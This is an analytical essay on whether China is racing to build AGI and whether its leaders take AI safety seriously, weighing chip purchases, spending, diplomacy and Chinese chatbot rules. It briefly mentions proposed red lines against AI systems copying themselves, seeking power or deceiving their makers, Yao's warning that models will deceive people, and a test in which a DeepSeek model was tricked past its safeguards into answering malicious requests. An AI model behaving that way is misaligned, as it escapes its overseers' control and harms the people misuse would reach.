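In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls. Chinese regulators then reportedly questioned the chip's security and pressed companies not to buy it. Washington later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. According to Graylin, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying it, and in spring 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had sold none.

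A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate, would probably want every good chip it could get. The refusals are evidence against China racing on that timetable. They fit better with a government willing to accept slower progress now to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grow.

China's refusal of the chips is much weaker evidence against a longer race to AGI than against a short one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with even odds that China is racing to reach AGI within a few years. If a country in such a race would refuse the chips 20 percent of the time, and a country outside it 60 percent, the refusal raises the probability that China is not in that race from 50 to 75 percent. But a country that planned to build AGI in fifteen years on its own chips might also refuse 60 percent of the time, so the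 refusal would not help the observer rule out that plan.

Beijing may have had other reasons for refusing the H20. The chip was poor at training large models, Beijing may have hoped to bargain for better ones, and the security worry may have been sincere. The H200 refusal is stronger evidence, because that chip would have been far more useful for training.

### Money and computing power

Graylin says American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI investment for 2025 to 2027. The major Chinese commitments that ChinaTalk described in early 2025 were far smaller. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years, and the Bank of China offered $140 billion in financing over five. Together they come to about $45 billion a year, or 6 percent of the American figure. The real gap is smaller, since this sum leaves out other Chinese companies and anything announced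 later. But not all of the bank's money was for AGI, since it covered robots, new materials and drones as well as chips and data centres.

Low spending could reflect the export controls more than a lack of ambition, because the controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000 chips each. But companies and local governments scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. The sceptic concludes that China lacked belief in AGI.

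Nobody can say with confidence whether this is still true. Irene Zhang wrote in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) that there was no reliable estimate of China's total computing power. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Electricity is easier to measure. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. China could therefore expand its computing power quickly if it gets enough good chips.

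Despite the small budgets, Chinese models are not far behind. VandeHei puts them about half a year behind the best American ones, and Graylin estimated two to three months in spring 2026. One explanation, from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, is that limited resources and government priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along "other axes of progress". A country that meant to put AI everywhere would want cheap, efficient models, but a country short of chips would also need them to reach AGI.

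### Can the published plans be trusted?

China has hidden large strategic projects before. It kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified in the early years, and under Mao it built secret cities for defence industries. Zhang thinks an AI model would be easier to hide than mines and factories, especially while so many companies are running data centres. Staffing a secret project would be harder, because China has few star AI researchers and they know one another well.

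Zhang and her colleagues tried to predict what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab built a model as good at hacking as Mythos. She gave a 45 percent chance that the government would keep it secret and use it only within the state and the lab. Schneider put the chance at 15 percent, partly because he thinks Xi has learned that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself. Even if Zhang is right, keeping a dangerous model secret would not mean that Beijing has a secret plan to build AGI.

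China could also want AGI and be content to come second. A fast follower lets a rival pay for failed experiments, then copies what works. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor to Beijing in 2024 who found "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race to AGI. This is one traveller's impression, but the strategy would explain both the modest spending and the short gap between Chinese and American models. The strategy makes sense only if being a few months late is not disastrous, so a government that chose it probably does not share Amodei's view of the final stretch.

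Chinese leaders may also have changed their minds. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that same month Xi spoke in Shanghai about AI's dangers. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", though some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely. Believing in such an explosion could lead the party either to race or to hold back. In September VandeHei still found Chinese officials focused on using AI across the economy, and there is no public sign that Beijing has since moved money or chips into an AGI project.

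### Signs that would settle it

Subsidies for robots are poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI, because its ageing population and shrinking workforce give it reason to want robots whether or not it wants AGI. Founders' speeches and the number of times AI appears in a plan are not much better. Choices that would advance AGI at the expense of robotics, or the reverse, are more useful evidence.

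| What to watch | Spreading useful AI | Racing to AGI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Many data centres serving users | A few huge clusters for training | Scattered in early 2025; unclear since |
| Foreign chips | Limits that protect Chinese chipmakers | Purchases of every good chip on offer | No H200 sales as of spring 2026 |
| State money | Factories, hospitals and government services | Giant training runs with no early payoff | Mostly broad programmes |
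| The best models | Open release or wide sale | Secret use by the state and a few labs | Open release of Kimi K3; talk of limits |

No single change would be enough to show that China is racing to build AGI. Beijing might restrict a model only because it feared hackers, or buy more Nvidia chips because Chinese companies needed them to serve customers. A large purchase of foreign chips would be much stronger evidence if the government also moved them into a few training centres and took leading researchers out of public view. If China planned to be a fast follower, it might do none of this until an American company had reached AGI.

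## Do China's leaders take AI safety seriously?

Wright's case for cooperation assumes that both governments have reason to fear the same disasters, such as a terrorist group with AI hackers that copy themselves. But a government may not fear a disaster it has good reason to fear, or may fear it and still refuse to give anything up to prevent it. Speeches are the weakest evidence of what China's leaders think, because they are so easy to make. Talks, institutions and binding rules are better evidence, and the best would be a sacrifice made for the sake of safety.

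### What the leaders have said

Many of the official warnings appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a motive to show that China would cooperate. The memo contains only encouraging statements.

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was vaguer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore, and offered to help write rules through the United Nations. In the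 passage MIRI quotes, he blamed the competition and did not say what AI itself might do.

That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China's leaders present their AI diplomacy each year. China published its non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. In it, China asked countries to assess risks, prevent misuse and share information about threats, but gave more space to data, computing infrastructure and help for developing countries.

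Xi went further when he spoke at the conference himself on 17 July 2026. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the speech, names both malicious use and loss of control, the danger that people will be unable to correct or stop an AI system. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". His specific promises were that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI centres with six regional groups and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. He set no date or budget for any safety measure and proposed no limit on model capabilities.

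Xi had asked for almost the same list of safety measures in April 2025, at the Politburo session where he urged the party to "win the advantage" in AI. He was speaking to his own officials, so the list was not written only to please foreigners. But the list had barely changed in fifteen months, despite very fast AI progress.

Xi also encouraged open-source AI in the 2026 speech, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly the same month. Nobody can use Zhang's stop button on a model once people have downloaded its weights, and Xi did not address this conflict in the speech.

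### What the talks have produced

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, alongside the United States and other countries. The signatories agreed that many AI risks cross borders and that countries should deal with them together, but they took on no obligations. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation, later defended the chip controls before the Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

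In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was more definite than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It was also easy to accept, since neither government was known to want AI to control those decisions, and it included no way to check compliance.

Scientists have gone much further in unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed "red lines" for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. They could not commit their governments to these limits. In April 2026, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appeared on a panel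 with the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to MIRI, he said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Official talks resumed under Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced agreements on tariffs and trade and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. The first AI dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) places it within the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, so trade officials rather than AI specialists ran the process.

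At the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting to be held by November, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on China's behalf. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

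The channel could help with one of Wright's worries, that a country might mistake a computer failure for an attack and strike back. It would do little to stop either country from building a dangerous system. Trump was the more reluctant of the two leaders to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he did not want new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It also reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

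AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, which is close to what he had said in July.

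The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but an agreement that only one government describes is hard to rely on. The agreement also leaves open how much human involvement it requires. A commander who approves a list of targets drawn up by an AI is "involved", even if he spends only a few seconds on each. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Institutions and rules inside China

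The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It appeared in 2025 and brings together existing universities and research institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. MIRI notes that all three have expressed concern about superhuman AI's deadly potential. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

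The association gives foreign governments someone to talk to and worried scientists a respectable platform. But it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to test a model or stop a release, so its existence is better evidence that Beijing tolerates these scientists' concern than that Beijing shares it.

The state does have that power through other bodies. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to assess the chatbots' security and register them with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies should check for. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers, but not loss of control.

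The tests companies must run are also better suited to censorship than to preventing catastrophe. A company must put together at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. A model that just meets that standard would answer one forbidden question in twenty. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty such questions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A government can tolerate an occasional embarrassing remark about a leader, but a single answer explaining how to make a biological weapon could lead to catastrophe.

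The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers the risks that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control. It is the clearest sign that the officials who write China's technical rules have considered catastrophic risks. However, the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

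In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, and acknowledged that users of an open model could remove its protections. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win customers, and Chinese and American models have changed a great deal since. Still, the gap is too large for bias alone to explain, and it suggests that passing China's compulsory tests did not make a model hard to misuse.

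### The case that it is cheap talk

Sceptics can accept all of this evidence and still conclude that China's leaders are not very worried. Voicing concern about AI makes China look responsible, above all to developing countries, to which Xi offered training and technology in the same speech as his warnings. In that speech he also celebrated the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, an international body that China had proposed a year earlier. Xi also risks little by asking for global rules while Trump refuses them. Trump again opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

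Safety talk also helps Beijing argue against the chip controls. Right after calling for human control of AI, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) mentions American restrictions on China's access to advanced technology alongside the remark. If AI is a common danger that calls for openness, those restrictions look like an obstacle to safety.

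The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), adds to the doubt because it also means security. Officials use it when discussing models that escape human control, leaks of personal data and chatbots that criticise the party. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of loss of control when the official mainly meant criticism of the party. China's compulsory tests emphasise political content, which supports the sceptics on this point.

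Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit him to anything. In a purely zero-sum game, cheap talk is worthless because a player should doubt anything his opponent wants him to believe. When the players' interests partly overlap, it can carry real information, since each may gain if the other understands him. How much weight to give Xi's speeches therefore depends partly on whether Wright is right that the two countries share some interests. The speeches can't settle that question by themselves, because someone who sees only a contest for power has no reason to listen to them unless he already thinks that a loose AI would hurt both countries.

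### How Beijing answered Amodei

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed combining a slowdown with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

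Stan also reported a reply from the commerce ministry, which accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" in AI. This was probably a mix-up, because the ministry had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was instead responding to American agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The ministry called distillation normal and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished companies for it. It also offered "constructive and professional" talks about AI's risks, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

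Neither ministry denied that AI was dangerous. They objected to who would have to make concessions. Some of Amodei's Chinese critics also take the dangers seriously. In April 2025 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the two countries should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". After the essay appeared, she told Global Times, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the newspaper that companies profit from making AI seem powerful and dangerous, but also that he thought the long-term risks deserved attention.

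Amodei was asking China to help manage a danger while it fell further behind the country proposing the arrangement. A government might refuse those terms whether or not it feared AI, so the refusal is poor evidence of insincerity. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this difficulty with the Associated Press, asking, if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

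Beijing had hinted at its own terms two weeks earlier, through a state broadcaster's social media account that often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account called for proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American companies were under the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for the two countries to decide together which AI issues were true security threats and which were only competition.

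The demand for equal rules is a reasonable starting point, and it could lead to the mutual inspection that a serious agreement would need. The second demand would give Beijing a say over the chip controls, which Washington is unlikely to accept. But China did not hold out for either. The first dialogue took place about three weeks later, and neither government announced that these conditions had been met, so Beijing seems to have wanted the talks more than the post implied.

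### Why the concern may be real

The best argument that China's leaders are sincere is that the Communist Party, which tolerates no rival centre of power, has an obvious reason to fear a machine it cannot control. Wright made a similar point in passing, saying that an authoritarian government may be keener than a democratic one to regulate AI. On this view, sceptics are wrong to treat political control as an alternative to safety. The rules China wrote to police chatbots have given officials a register of models, routine testing and the power to refuse approval. Officials could use the same system to test whether models can help make biological weapons or copy themselves.

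Some of the concern also comes from people who don't need to win over foreigners. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks, ABC News reports. This suggests that powerful officials treat AI as a source of danger as well as an industry to promote. It doesn't show that he fears a runaway AI, because intelligence chiefs have other reasons to want new systems of control.

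The wish for looser chip controls doesn't fully explain Xi's interest in AI safety talks either. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Xi still asked Trump for more coordination on AI safety. If safety talks were only a bargaining tool, that would have been a natural moment to withhold them, although Xi also had tariffs and Taiwan to consider.

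China's leaders have not shown that they will accept losses for the sake of AI safety. Companies spend time and money complying with the content rules, but those rules serve mainly political ends. The official statements include no offer to delay a powerful model or keep its weights private. In July 2026, regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, and Chinese companies would lose customers as a result. Beijing might impose the limits to keep dangerous tools away from hackers, or simply to keep useful ones away from rivals. Safety would be the more likely motive if regulators also kept the most dangerous models from companies and users at home.
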